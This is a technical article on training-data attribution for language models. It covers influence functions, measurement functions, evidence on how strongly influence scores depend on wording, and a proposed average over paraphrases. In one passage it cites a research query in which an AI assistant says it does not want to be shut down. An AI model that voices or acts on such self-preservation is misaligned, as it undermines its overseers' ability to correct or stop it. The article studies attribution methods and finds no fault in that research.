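# Paraphrase-averaged measurement functions for training-data attribution of generated text

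## What a training-data attribution score explains

Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. For a language model, the behaviour in question is usually a completion, the text the model generated in reply to a prompt. An attribution method scores each training document for its part in that completion. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, and to judge whether a model is reproducing a passage or drawing on something more general.

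In an invented example, someone asks a model who the first President of the United States was, and the model writes "The first President of the United States was George Washington." Two documents in the training set look relevant. One reads "The first President of the French Republic was Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte", which has the same sentence pattern but states a different fact. The other reads "George Washington took the oath in New York in April 1789; nobody had held the American presidency before him", which states the same fact in quite different words. Which of the two is responsible for the completion?

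The French document may well have done more to make the model produce that exact wording, so a method that ranks it first hasn't necessarily failed, even though most people would pick the second document. Whether it has failed depends on what "responsible for the completion" means, and someone has to define that before computing any scores.

### The measurement function

The measurement function determines what an attribution score explains. It takes the parameters of a trained model (the numbers that training adjusts) and returns a number whose dependence on the training data we want to explain. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of a training example as the difference between the measurement on a model trained with all the data and the measurement on a model trained without that example. In practice, an influence score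 estimates how much giving one document more weight in training would change the measurement.

This definition does not specify which number to use. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, call this quantity the evaluation function and note that the usual choices are the loss on a test example or the model's raw output. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable "behavior of interest", and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) deliberately leaves the notion of behaviour open.

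### The influence-function formula

The direct way to score a document is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the two models. For a large language model, this requires a full training run per document, which is impractical. Influence functions, a technique from the robust statistics of the 1970s, use calculus to estimate the difference without retraining.

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over all documents. Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum shifts slightly, and under some regularity conditions the implicit function theorem gives the rate at which it shifts. Multiplying that rate by the slope of the measurement function $f$ gives the formula that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied to models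 of up to 52 billion parameters:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*)$$

The first factor, $\nabla_\theta f$, is the query gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the measurement fastest. The last factor is the training gradient, the direction that raises the loss on document $z$. The formula has a minus sign because training moves against this gradient.

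The inverse of the Hessian $H$ sits between them. The Hessian is the matrix that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. One extra document can shift the parameters only a little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small move there would worsen the fit to the rest of the training set, but it can shift them much further where the loss is flat. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by shrinking the sharply curved directions and stretching the flat ones.

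A positive score means that giving the document more weight would raise the measurement. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training documents, approximates adding a copy of the document, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ approximates removing one.

The measurement function enters this formula in exactly one place, the query gradient. Swap one measurement for another and the Hessian and all the training gradients stay as they were. The same holds for the approximations that make the formula usable at scale:

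- EK-FAC, the method of Grosse and colleagues, replaces the Hessian with a layer-by-layer approximation that is cheap to invert.
- TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), compresses the gradients by projection, corrects them with an approximate Hessian and scores every candidate document against the query, for models of up to 8 billion parameters.
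- Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and takes the dot product or cosine of the two gradients.

### What the formula approximates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training reached it. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with the measured changes in test loss after deleting single examples and retraining. For a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the changes produced by retraining from scratch.

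They then tried a different reference, a local re-optimisation called the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and lowers the weight of one example, with penalties for changing the network's other predictions and for moving far from its current parameters. The correlation with this reference was 0.98. For ResNet-20, a convolutional image network, the correlation was 0.09 with the earlier reference and 0.81 with the local re-optimisation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses the local re-optimisation as its reference when it scores whole groups of examples.

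Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain the poor match with retraining differently. They call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, and deleting one example from a large set changes the outcome far less than this randomness does. On small models, they found that influence functions do predict the shift in the distribution of outcomes. The two explanations could both be partly right.

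Wei and colleagues suggest a more modest reading for anyone who has only the finished model, in which the score describes how sensitive that model is to a document now rather than what the document contributed during training. When they compared the estimates with actual further training, gradient similarity matched well at first but got worse as training went on. Influence functions were more stable but never matched as well as gradient similarity did at its best.

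A high score is therefore poor evidence that the model would have answered differently without the document. It gives some indication of whether the document raises or lowers the measurement under small changes to the current model. This makes the choice of measurement more important, because that direction is most of the information in the score.

### Why the exact string is the default

A language model gives a probability to each next token, given everything before it. The probability of a whole completion $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of those probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

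$$\log p(y \mid x; \theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

The exact-string measurement is the log-probability of the completion in the exact words the model produced. Grosse and colleagues use it as their $f$. It became standard partly because the training loss is the same sum over tokens with a minus sign, so the code that computes training gradients also computes the query gradient. It is also differentiable, unlike a judgment of whether the model stated the right fact, and it needs no human labels, only the text the model has already written.

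But that sum includes every token, whether it carries the fact or the phrasing. The example of the two presidents can show the effect with invented numbers, treating each word as one token. Extra weight on the French document raises the log-probability of the six words it shares with the completion ("the", "first", "President", "of", "the", "was") by 0.03 each, and lowers that of "George" by 0.05. Extra weight on the oath document raises "George" by 0.10 and changes nothing else. The French document therefore scores 0.13 and the oath document 0.10, so the French document ranks higher even though it made the correct name less likely.

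Well-known facts can make the imbalance worse. A token that the model already predicted with near certainty has a log-probability close to its maximum of zero, and more training can hardly raise it. If "George" is nearly certain once the model has written "was", that token adds little to the query gradient. The opening "The" was less predictable, since the reply could have started with "George" or "It", so it can add a good deal. Something similar happens in practice. For one query, Grosse and colleagues found that the top documents for an 810-million-parameter model shared short runs of tokens with the completion but hardly any of its meaning.

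One solution is to measure fewer tokens. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) lets the model generate its intermediate steps and then measures only the log-probability of the correct final answer. In the invented case, measuring "George" alone gives the oath document 0.10 and the French one −0.05, which is the order most people wanted. This works when the content is in one short, fixed answer, but in a paragraph of advice or a refusal, usually no single token contains the content.

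### Three choices behind every score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, turn this into a general framework. An influence question, in their account, needs a behaviour $B$ to measure (their term for the measurement function), an intervention on the training example, and a counterfactual training process that turns the intervention into a new model. With those three in place, the influence of example $k$ on a query $q$ is

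$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\big]$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the actual model, $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the counterfactual one, and the expectation covers randomness in training. Leave-one-out combines removal with full retraining. Influence functions combine a tiny increase in weight with local re-optimisation, and gradient similarity combines an increase in weight with a single training step. Two methods can therefore disagree because one of them estimates badly, which Li and colleagues call approximation error, or because they have different targets, which they call specification mismatch.

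To isolate the mismatch, they used regularised logistic regression, a model simple enough that they could compute the counterfactuals accurately. They trained it on 20,000 examples from FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and used 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidate examples to rank. They repeated this over three random seeds. Starting from the same trained model, they changed one of the three choices at a time and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

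| What changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and the smallest increase in weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and the largest increase in weight | 0.771 |
| Training process | One training step and five | 0.957 |
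| Training process | One training step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 |

The logit is the raw score the model gives the correct class, and the hard margin is that score minus the best score of any wrong class. Both seem like reasonable measures of how well the model does on a picture, as does the loss. Replacing the loss with the logit gives a τ of 0.408, which means that about 30 percent of all pairs of training examples swap order. The logit and the loss agreed on whether an example helps or harms for only 57 percent of candidates. The behaviour changes in these three comparisons are exact, so the differences are not estimation error. A small convolutional network on a second image set gave a τ of 0.944 for the hard margin and 0.501 for the logit. The training process also matters, and it produces the largest gap in the table.

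A result from Li and colleagues explains the soft margin row. They prove that if one behaviour is a strictly increasing function of another, the two give identical exact rankings for a given query, and the soft margin is related to the loss in this way. For the same reason, replacing a completion's log-probability with its probability, or dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, doesn't change the ranking. To get a different ranking, one has to measure something that the probability of that one string doesn't determine.

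In a test on a language model, the choice of measurement strongly affected which bad training examples were found. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation taken from a different question. They then checked how well various attribution scores picked out each kind of bad example, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.1. Measurements on the answer token reached 0.64 to 0.94 for wrong answers, while the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss over the whole response was better at finding bad explanations than bad answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the many explanation tokens diluted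 the signal from the answer, which is the same problem as in the presidents example.

A new measurement may work well with one estimator and badly with another. When Li and colleagues searched for mislabelled images, replacing the loss with the logit raised the detection score of TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, from 0.349 to 0.602. The same replacement lowered the score of LiSSA, an iterative way of applying the inverse Hessian, from 0.535 to 0.421. None of the behaviours they compared was an average over rewordings.

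The measurement function determines what an attribution score explains, so a better estimator would not settle whether the French document or the oath document should rank higher. The exact-string measurement is the right one for finding out why the model produced that string of words, even though it puts the French document near the top. Finding out where the model got the fact requires a measurement that doesn't depend on a single wording. One candidate is the mean log-probability of many rewordings of the completion, given the same prompt.

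## How strongly influence scores depend on wording

Averaging over rewordings is useful only if the wording of a completion strongly affects influence scores. That was an assumption in the presidents example. Experiments on real models partly support it, but most of them involved rewording something other than the completion, and some of their results have a different explanation.

### Word order and model size

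In 2023 Grosse and colleagues wrote synthetic training sequences for a query about the first President of the United States and compared their influence. Sequences with the key phrases in the opposite order from the query had near-zero influence.

A likely reason is that a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Training on "the first President was George Washington" teaches it to predict the name from the office, while training on "George Washington was the first President" teaches it to predict the office from the name. The exact-string measurement for this query includes only the first kind. The oath document also puts the name before the office, so its score of 0.10 in the invented example was probably too high.

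A near-zero score for the reversed sentence may be correct. If training on one order has no effect on the other, the score should be near zero, because the model fails to connect two sentences that any reader would treat as the same statement.

Grosse and colleagues' results on model size are more encouraging. One of their queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant says it does not want to be shut down. The 810-million-parameter model's top documents matched only short runs of tokens in this query, with shared words including "continue" and "existing". One of these documents was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and another was about an Israeli coalition government. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top document was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These have few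 words in common with the completion but share its theme. Grosse and colleagues also split the scores by layer and found the most abstract matches mainly in the middle layers, and they report influence across languages.

So some of the dependence on shared words is a weakness of small models. This evidence is limited because Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and used only the parameters in each network's multilayer perceptron layers. Still, the other experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or far fewer, so their results may exaggerate how much wording matters in a larger model.

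### Rewording the prompt

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* varied the wording of the prompt while keeping the answer fixed. The test used 5,415 facts, an 8-billion-parameter model and 19.6 million candidate sentences from Wikipedia. Each fact had three prompts. For a birthplace, these were the original, "X was born in the city of:", the shorter "X was born in", and "The birthplace of X is", which moves the name away from the start.

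The test used two metrics. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures whether a method finds sentences that state the fact. A fact scores 1 if the top-ranked sentence states it, 1/2 if the first one that does is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The MRR is the average score over all facts. The tail-patch score measures whether the retrieved sentences affect the model. Starting from the finished model, the experimenters took one more training step on a single retrieved sentence and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten sentences for each fact.

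The table compares TrackStar with two methods that don't use the model being studied. BM25 is a keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query. Gecko is a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts can be compared. The last row uses the sentences that the dataset marks as stating the fact.

| Method | MRR, original prompt | MRR, shorter prompt | MRR, name moved | Tail-patch, original prompt | Tail-patch, shorter prompt | Tail-patch, name moved |
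|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.331 | 0.299 | +0.90% | +1.16% | +0.79% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.617 | 0.603 | +0.41% | +0.57% | +0.22% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.579 | +0.31% | +0.30% | +0.01% |
| Marked sentences | – | – | – | +0.52% | +0.55% | +0.39% |

The order of the methods hardly changes between prompts. With every prompt, BM25 and Gecko are better at finding sentences that state the fact, and TrackStar is better at finding sentences that influence the model. But TrackStar's MRR falls by 18 percent from the first prompt to the third, while Gecko's falls by 7 percent and BM25's rises slightly. The share of facts for which TrackStar ranks a supporting sentence in its top ten falls from 49.6 to 42.4 percent.

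The last row is the most informative about wording, because only the prompt differs across its three columns. The same sentences raise the probability of the same answers by 0.55% with one prompt and 0.39% with another. Some of this difference could come from how likely the answers were to begin with, since a more probable answer has less room to rise. Still, a document's effect on an answer depends partly on the words around the answer.

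This test probably understates the problem for ordinary completions. The measurement covered only the answer, usually a short name, and not the prompt, so it left out most of the kind of phrasing that concerns us in a generated paragraph. The results are also averages over thousands of facts and don't compare the sentences retrieved under each prompt. One supporting sentence could replace another from one prompt to the next without changing a fact's MRR.

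Even with such short answers, the top documents tended to resemble the prompt template in phrasing. TrackStar corrects for this by estimating the Hessian partly from the gradients of the queries themselves, which shrinks the directions that all the queries share, including those tied to the template. Adding this correction raised MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 and the tail-patch score slightly, from 0.87% to 0.90%.

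The second figure is a little surprising because pushing the documents that imitate the template down the ranking should have lowered the tail-patch score if they had been the most influential. The score didn't fall, which suggests that part of the credit they had received was noise. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* interprets the result the same way. The correction needs many queries that share a template, so it isn't available for a single completion. It is also incomplete. When TrackStar searched the full training corpus for the source of "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", its top result was a text saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This is a real case of the French document, with the same sentence pattern and a different fact.

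### Finding the sentences that taught a fact

A sentence that states a fact may not be the one that taught it to the model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the relevant data to get closer to the actual source. The larger models had about 356 million parameters. One training set had 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection, and the other had 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia.

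They took facts from a benchmark in which each fact links two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and has three templates. They kept only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For each of these facts that the full model knew, they deleted every sentence containing both entities, as well as sentences containing only one, unless that entity was very common. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

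Of the 113 facts that the full Common Corpus model got right with all three templates, the second model still got 61 right despite the deletion. For Wikipedia, it was 398 out of 659. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore limited the attribution test to the facts that only the full model got right, 52 for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. The full model had plausibly learned these facts from the deleted sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

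The methods mostly failed to rank sentences containing both entities highly. Precision@10, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that are correct, reached at most 35 percent for Common Corpus and 26 percent for Wikipedia. The same methods did much better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars".

Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the top ten for facts. The figures below come from the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, except for the last two, which are ranges. The categories overlap.

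| Kind of sentence in the top ten | Share |
|---|---|
| Mentions only one of the two entities | 66% |
| Mentions both entities | 19% |
| Has no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." | 22% |
| States the same relation with a different answer | 4–9% |
| Contains the relation phrase and neither entity | 2–13% |

In the presidents example, the document that outranked the right one had the same phrasing and a different fact. That case corresponds to the fourth row, one of the smallest. Far more often, the top sentences mention Paris or France without connecting them, and most of the verbless fragments do the same. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments' high ranking on a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

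Some of the sentences that mention only one of the names may deserve a high rank. A model that has often seen "France" is more likely to answer "France" to any question about a country, so these sentences can help it reach the right answer without stating the fact. The experiment treated them as possible evidence, since it deleted many of them along with the sentences containing both names, but Precision@10 counts them as misses. Precision@10 can also be too lenient, because it counts a sentence that mentions both Paris and France as a hit even if the sentence doesn't say that one is the capital of the other.

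A second part of the experiment tried to remove the effect of shared wording. Besides scoring each training sentence $z$ on the correct statement $s^+$, such as "Paris is in France", Sindlinger and colleagues scored it on a false version $s^-$, such as "Paris is in Germany", and took the difference:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-)$$

They call this difference the influence contrast. The influence formula is linear in the query gradient, so subtracting two scores is the same as using the measurement function $\log p(s^+) - \log p(s^-)$. Both statements begin with "Paris is in", so the log-probability of that opening cancels, leaving the difference in log-probability between "France" and "Germany" after those words. The cancellation is only approximate in their experiment, because they scaled each gradient to the same length before comparing.

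For facts, the contrast found supporting sentences about as often as the score on the correct statement alone. If shared wording had been the main thing hiding those sentences, removing most of it should have brought more of them to the top. The contrast made a large difference for two of the grammatical patterns: reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself") and words like "anymore" and "at all", which usually need a negation.

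The contrast requires a matching false statement and knowledge of which one is true, so it is hard to apply to a paragraph of advice. It also doesn't show how the scores change with phrasing. Sindlinger and colleagues used the three templates to decide whether a model knew a fact. They break down accuracy by template, but not attribution results.

The grammar experiments show one sign of dependence on exact words. The retrieved sentences that had the right grammatical pattern usually also contained the same key word as the query. With the largest training set, this was true of 96.3 percent of the retrieved reflexive sentences and 79.0 percent of those with words like "anymore". These figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each word was among all the sentences with that pattern. If most reflexive sentences in the corpus contain "himself", a method that ignored the choice of pronoun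 would also mostly retrieve sentences with "himself". All the attribution results also come from one training run per setting, so the percentages could change with another random seed.

### Rewording whole sentences

The experiment closest to a test of rewording seems at first to show that wording hardly matters. In *Similarity, Transformation and the Newly Found Invariance of Influence Functions* (2025), Liu and Penn took 50 short factual sentences, such as "Alexander conquered Persia", and wrote four versions of each:

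- Passive: "Persia was conquered by Alexander."
- Cleft: "It was Persia that Alexander conquered."
- Object first: "Persia, Alexander conquered."
- Verb phrase first: "Conquered Persia, Alexander did."

They added the versions to a small training set from Wikipedia, fine-tuned GPT-2 on it and ran two comparisons. In the first, they computed the influence of each version on the log-probability of the original sentence. In the second, which they call entity invariance, they computed the influence between the name "Alexander" and each version, then subtracted the influence between the name and the original. They did the same with sentence embeddings, using cosine similarity in place of influence.

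Influence and embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.93 across both comparisons. Liu and Penn take this as evidence that influence functions point towards a deeper encoding of meaning, and conclude that influence is resilient to changes in grammar under certain conditions.

The correlation is weak evidence because Liu and Penn compressed the influence scores with the arctangent, which maps all numbers into the range from about −1.571 to 1.571. The raw scores run into the millions, and any large score, positive or negative, ends up very close to one end of that range. For one sentence, the passive had a raw score of about 30,000 and the version with the verb phrase first had about 3.3 million, roughly a hundred times as much. After compression, both are 1.571 to three decimal places.

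The remaining correlation comes mostly from the gap between the two comparisons. In the first, nearly all the influence scores are positive and the cosine similarities are around 0.9. In the second, nearly all the influence scores are negative and the differences in cosine similarity are slightly below zero. Pooling the two gives two tight, distant clusters, which produce a high correlation regardless of how the scores vary within each cluster. Keeping only the sign of each influence score, and replacing each embedding score with the average for its comparison, still gives a correlation of about 0.94. The reported figure is therefore almost no evidence that the two methods agree on individual sentences.

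In the first comparison, embedding similarity and influence rank the changes differently. By median embedding similarity, the passive is closest to the original and the cleft is second, but by median influence the cleft is third and the passive last. With the compression undone, the median influence is about 1.3 million for the passive and 3.7 million for the version with the verb phrase first. The passive may score lowest because it is the only version that keeps no two neighbouring words of the original together in the same order. This explanation would fit the word-order result of Grosse and colleagues, but Liu and Penn did not test it.

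The claim of resilience is based on the second comparison. A Friedman test, which checks whether some versions consistently rank above others, found no significant difference among the four reworded versions (p = 0.983). But the test would also find no difference if the scores varied wildly between versions without any version consistently ranking higher. It also doesn't compare the four versions with the original. If influence were invariant, every difference from the original would be close to zero. Most of the differences are in the hundreds of thousands or millions, and in 195 out of 200 cases the reworded sentence had less influence than the original. When Liu and Penn replaced the names with invented ones, the test found a significant difference among the four versions (p = 0.008).

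Liu and Penn's raw numbers are better evidence that wording matters than that it doesn't. They note that influence is symmetric, so two sentences get the same score if the training example and the query are swapped. Their first comparison can therefore be read as one training sentence scored against four wordings of the completion. Read this way, a single training sentence's score can change a hundredfold with the wording of the completion, and for a few sentences it changes sign. This is limited evidence about ordinary rewordings, because GPT-2 is small and "Conquered Persia, Alexander did" is not a natural wording.

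### Wording and factual support are separate problems

It is easy to confuse the complaint that exact-string scores change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't with the complaint that the top-ranked documents don't state the fact. A method can have either problem without the other. BM25 scores depend entirely on matching words, yet BM25 finds supporting sentences much more often than TrackStar does. A method could also give identical scores for every wording of "Paris is in France" and still rank sentences that merely mention Paris at the top.

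The second complaint doesn't always identify an error. In the TrackStar experiment, one training step on a retrieved sentence raised the probability of the answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.52% for the sentences marked as stating the fact. When the search covered the whole training corpus, the figures were 2.11% for TrackStar and 0.83% for BM25. So the documents that influence functions rank highly do raise the answer's probability more in the finished model, at least over a single step. Many of the documents that most affect the model will not contain the fact, so a search engine is a better way to find a passage that confirms the answer.

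Averaging over rewordings is meant to address the first complaint. The word-order result, the change in effect between prompts and the raw scores of Liu and Penn are reasonably good evidence for that complaint. The size of the problem in a large model is much less certain, because the top documents for the shutdown query changed so much between the 810-million-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models.

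For short facts, however, averaging may not help much with the second complaint. Nearly every rewording of "Paris is the capital of France" still contains both names, so a document that just mentions Paris keeps most of its advantage. Averaging could push down documents that share only the sentence pattern, like the one about Gerlaw City, but these were a small part of the top ten in the Wikipedia experiment.

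Longer completions could be different, since many more of the tokens in a paragraph of advice or a refusal reflect phrasing. The rewording experiments used only short facts. *Concept Influence* makes the related argument that, for such behaviour, loss-based scores favour documents tied to generic features of the query. Averaging should matter most for completions like the shutdown dialogue, which Grosse and colleagues scored in a single wording.

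## Averaging log-probability over rewordings: the definition

Scoring something like the shutdown dialogue in many wordings takes a paraphraser, which can be a person, a program or another language model. Given a completion $y$, the paraphraser produces each possible rewording $r$ with some probability, and these probabilities make up the rewording distribution $Q$. The paraphrase-averaged measurement is the log-probability that the model under study gives to a rewording after the original prompt $x$, averaged over $Q$:

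$$f_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim Q}\big[\log p(r \mid x; \theta)\big]$$

Nobody can list every rewording of a paragraph, so in practice one takes $K$ rewordings, $r_1$ to $r_K$, with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1:

$$f_Q(\theta) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p(r_k \mid x; \theta)$$

The paraphraser writes the rewordings once, before the gradient computation, and they stay fixed while the parameters $\theta$ vary. When a model rewords its own completion, a change in its parameters would also change which rewordings it writes. Fixing the list keeps that effect out of the score.

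### Which strings to average, and with what weights

The formula doesn't settle whether the completion itself belongs on the list. If it does, with the same weight as everything else, the result is a mixture of the two measurements:

$$\frac{K}{K+1}\, f_Q(\theta) + \frac{1}{K+1} \log p(y \mid x; \theta)$$

If the average includes the original completion along with four rewordings, that exact string still makes up a fifth of the measurement. Averaging is meant to make the measurement depend less on the exact wording, so it makes more sense to leave the completion out and discard any rewording that repeats it word for word.

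*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) defines its loss as a per-token mean. Dividing by length doesn't affect a ranking based on one string, but it does affect a ranking based on an average over rewordings, because they have different lengths. Suppose one rewording has 10 tokens, another has 40, and the name "George" occurs once in each. If a document raises the log-probability of "George" by 0.10 in both and changes nothing else, the per-token mean rises by 0.01 in the short rewording and 0.0025 in the long one. The document gets less credit for the second only because that rewording is longer. With total log-probabilities, it gets 0.10 for each.

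Totals are therefore the better default, but a long rewording contains more tokens that carry only phrasing, and these add to its share of the result. Translations can have the same problem. Janeiro and colleagues measured one common tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and found about 4.9 characters per token in English but only 3.6 to 3.8 in Portuguese, French and Spanish, so a translation usually has more terms in its sum. Asking for rewordings of similar length would help with both problems.

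Independent draws from $Q$ should have equal weights, $w_k = 1/K$, because that gives an unbiased estimate of $f_Q$. A sentence drawn twice therefore counts twice. Anyone who removes duplicates to save computation has to add their weight to the copy that is kept.

### The influence score is an average too

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. The influence formula multiplies the query gradient by factors that don't depend on the measurement, so the averaging carries straight through to the score:

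$$\mathcal{I}_{f_Q}(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{I}_k(z)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_k(z)$ is the influence of document $z$ on the log-probability of rewording $r_k$. The framework of Wei and colleagues already covers this case, since their evaluation function may be a sum over several test instances. The result doesn't depend on the approximations in influence functions. It would also hold if we removed the document and retrained the model, because the change in an average is the average of the changes.

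Scoring every document against each rewording and averaging the scores gives the same ranking as averaging the gradients first and scoring every document once. The first method takes more work, but it also shows whether a document scores well on all the rewordings or ranks high because of only one.

The table shows the invented effects from the presidents example applied to three rewordings. The French document still raises each word it shares with the text by 0.03 and lowers "George" by 0.05, wherever those words occur. The oath document still raises "George" by 0.10.

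| Text | French document | Oath document |
|---|---|---|
| The completion | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| "America's first president was George Washington." | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| "George Washington was the first US president." | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| "The US presidency began with George Washington." | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the three rewordings | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The oath document now ranks first. The French document keeps a small positive score because two of the rewordings still contain "first president". A paraphraser that avoided those words would have lowered that score.

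Rescaling the gradients complicates this a little. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale theirs, which turns the scores into cosines. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, also normalises, because this keeps training sentences with large gradients from dominating. Whether the mean of the scores still equals the score of the mean depends on which gradient one rescales:

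- Rescaling a training document's gradient multiplies all its scores by the same factor, so the equality holds.
- Rescaling the averaged query gradient divides every document's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.
- Rescaling each rewording's gradient before averaging does change the ranking. It amounts to unequal weights, with less weight on rewordings that have large gradients.

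Averaging cosine scores is the last of these, although it looks like the plain mean. It may be sensible, but it measures something slightly different.

### The averaged part and the phrasing part

Adding and subtracting $f_Q$ splits the exact-string measurement in two:

$$\log p(y \mid x; \theta) = \underbrace{f_Q(\theta)}_{\text{averaged part}} + \underbrace{\big[\log p(y \mid x; \theta) - f_Q(\theta)\big]}_{\text{phrasing part}}$$

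By linearity, every document's exact-string score splits the same way. The French document's score of 0.13 is the sum of 0.03 from the averaged part and 0.10 from the phrasing part. The oath document's score of 0.10 comes entirely from the averaged part.

The phrasing part compares the probability of the completion with that of a typical rewording. A document scores highly on it by making the completion's exact wording more likely relative to other ways of saying the same thing. This is nearly the opposite of the influence contrast used by Sindlinger and colleagues, in which the shared phrasing cancels. The phrasing part takes the difference between scores for statements of the same fact in different words, so the shared content cancels and the phrasing remains.

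An investigator who suspects that a model copied a passage, or picked up a house style or template, would want the ranking by the phrasing part. For tracing the source of bad advice, the ranking by the averaged part is more useful, since the advice is just as bad in other words. The exact-string ranking uses the sum of the two parts, so it doesn't separate influence on content from influence on wording. A document that contains the whole completion word for word could rank near the top of all three lists, because training on it teaches the model both the content and the wording.

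People who want credit for their work may also differ in which ranking they care about. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that programmers may care more about recognising an algorithm than recognising the exact code. It makes this point about attribution by similarity, which compares the output with existing texts. For attribution by causal influence, it warns that the attributed documents may look unconnected to the generated text. A document with a high averaged score therefore need not resemble the completion in any way a reader would notice.

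If the rewordings of the shutdown dialogue say "go on" and "present" instead of "continue" and "existing", the mathematics predicts that any credit the text about Anglican bishops got for sharing the original words will move into the phrasing part. Nobody seems to have checked this on a real model.

The averaged part includes everything the rewordings have in common, which can be the names, the language, the level of formality, or how likely the model is to answer this prompt at all. Calling it "the content" would therefore be a mistake. It also depends on the paraphraser, because averaging doesn't cancel a habit that appears in all the rewordings.

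### Mean, log-sum and maximum

Averaging the logarithms isn't the only way to combine several rewordings into one number. One could add up their probabilities and take the logarithm of the total, or keep only the most probable rewording. Writing $p_k$ for the probability of rewording $r_k$, the three options are:

| Combination | Measurement | Weight of rewording $k$ in the query gradient |
|---|---|---|
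| Mean | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$ | $1/K$ |
| Log-sum | $\log \sum_k p_k$ | $p_k / \sum_j p_j$ |
| Maximum | $\max_k \log p_k$ | 1 for the most probable, 0 for the others |

The weights for the log-sum follow from the chain rule, together with the fact that $\nabla p_k = p_k \nabla \log p_k$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \sum_k p_k = \frac{\sum_k \nabla_\theta\, p_k}{\sum_j p_j} = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_k$$

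In the log-sum, each rewording counts in proportion to its share of the total probability. If two wordings have probabilities 0.01 and 0.00000001, the first has 99.9999 percent of the total, so the second barely affects the log-sum. The mean gives each wording half the weight. The next table shows how much each measurement rises if a document doubles the probability of one wording and leaves the other unchanged.

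| Combination | Value | Rise if the likely wording doubles | Rise if the unlikely wording doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −11.51 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Log-sum | −4.61 | 0.69 | 0.000001 |
| Maximum | −4.61 | 0.69 | 0 |

Two wordings differ in probability by a factor of about a million if each of 20 tokens is half as probable in one as in the other. For paragraph-length text, the log-sum will therefore often behave like the maximum.

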